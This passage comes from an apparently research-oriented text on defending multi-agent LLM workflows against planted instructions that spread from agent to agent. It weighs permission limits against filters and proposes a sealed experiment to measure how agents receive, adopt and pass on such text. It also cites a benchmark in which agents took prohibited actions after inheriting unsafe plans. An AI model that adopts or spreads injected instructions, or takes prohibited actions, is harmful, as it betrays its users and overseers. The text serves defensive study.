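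Whether a permission limit beats a filter still depends on how much harm each agent can do and how often the filter misses attacks. If the coordinator can do 10 units of harm and each worker one, the unprotected worst case is 14.5. A permission limit that reduces the coordinator's harm to one unit lowers the worst case to 5.5. A filter at the coordinator lowers it to 2.9 if it misses 20 per cent of attacks, but only to 13.05 if it misses 90 per cent. The filter is therefore better only when its miss rate is below about 38 per cent. A cautious defender who can afford one measure should choose the permission limit, and add the filter if money remains.

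Closing unnecessary entry points is also safe advice, because it gives the attacker fewer options and leaves the links between agents intact. Cutting links is less certain to help, since agents may need them to check one another's claims. How many filters to deploy, how much mixing models helps, and whether to isolate or filter all depend on quantities that nobody has measured together.

### An experiment to estimate the rest

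One experiment could supply most of the missing data. Researchers would run a real workflow in a sealed environment, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous actions, and place test instructions at each entry point. For every contact, they would record whether the recipient received the text, adopted it and passed it on, and what harm the recipient could then have done.

The benchmark in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* shows why exposure and adoption should be measured separately. Its agents took prohibited actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent when they took over work that already contained an unsafe plan. The benchmark did not test whether those agents would infect others, so it provides only one of the probabilities needed to model a cascade.

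The coordinator example has 18 directed links. Estimating each link's probability to within about 10 percentage points takes up to 96 independent trials, or 1,728 for all the links. The researchers should use many different texts, because repeating one text 96 times reveals little about others. They should run each text against every agent, once with a shared model and once with a mixture, to measure how often the agents fail together. In separate runs, they would give an adaptive attacker a fixed number of attempts against each filter and measure how well the protected system does harmless work.

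In the last step, the researchers would test the game itself by using half of the texts to choose a defence, then letting new attackers choose their own seeds and texts against it. They would compare the result with simple rules on the same budget, such as filtering the agent with the most readers or limiting the permissions of the most dangerous agent. If the optimised defence did no better, the simple rule would be preferable because it needs far less data.
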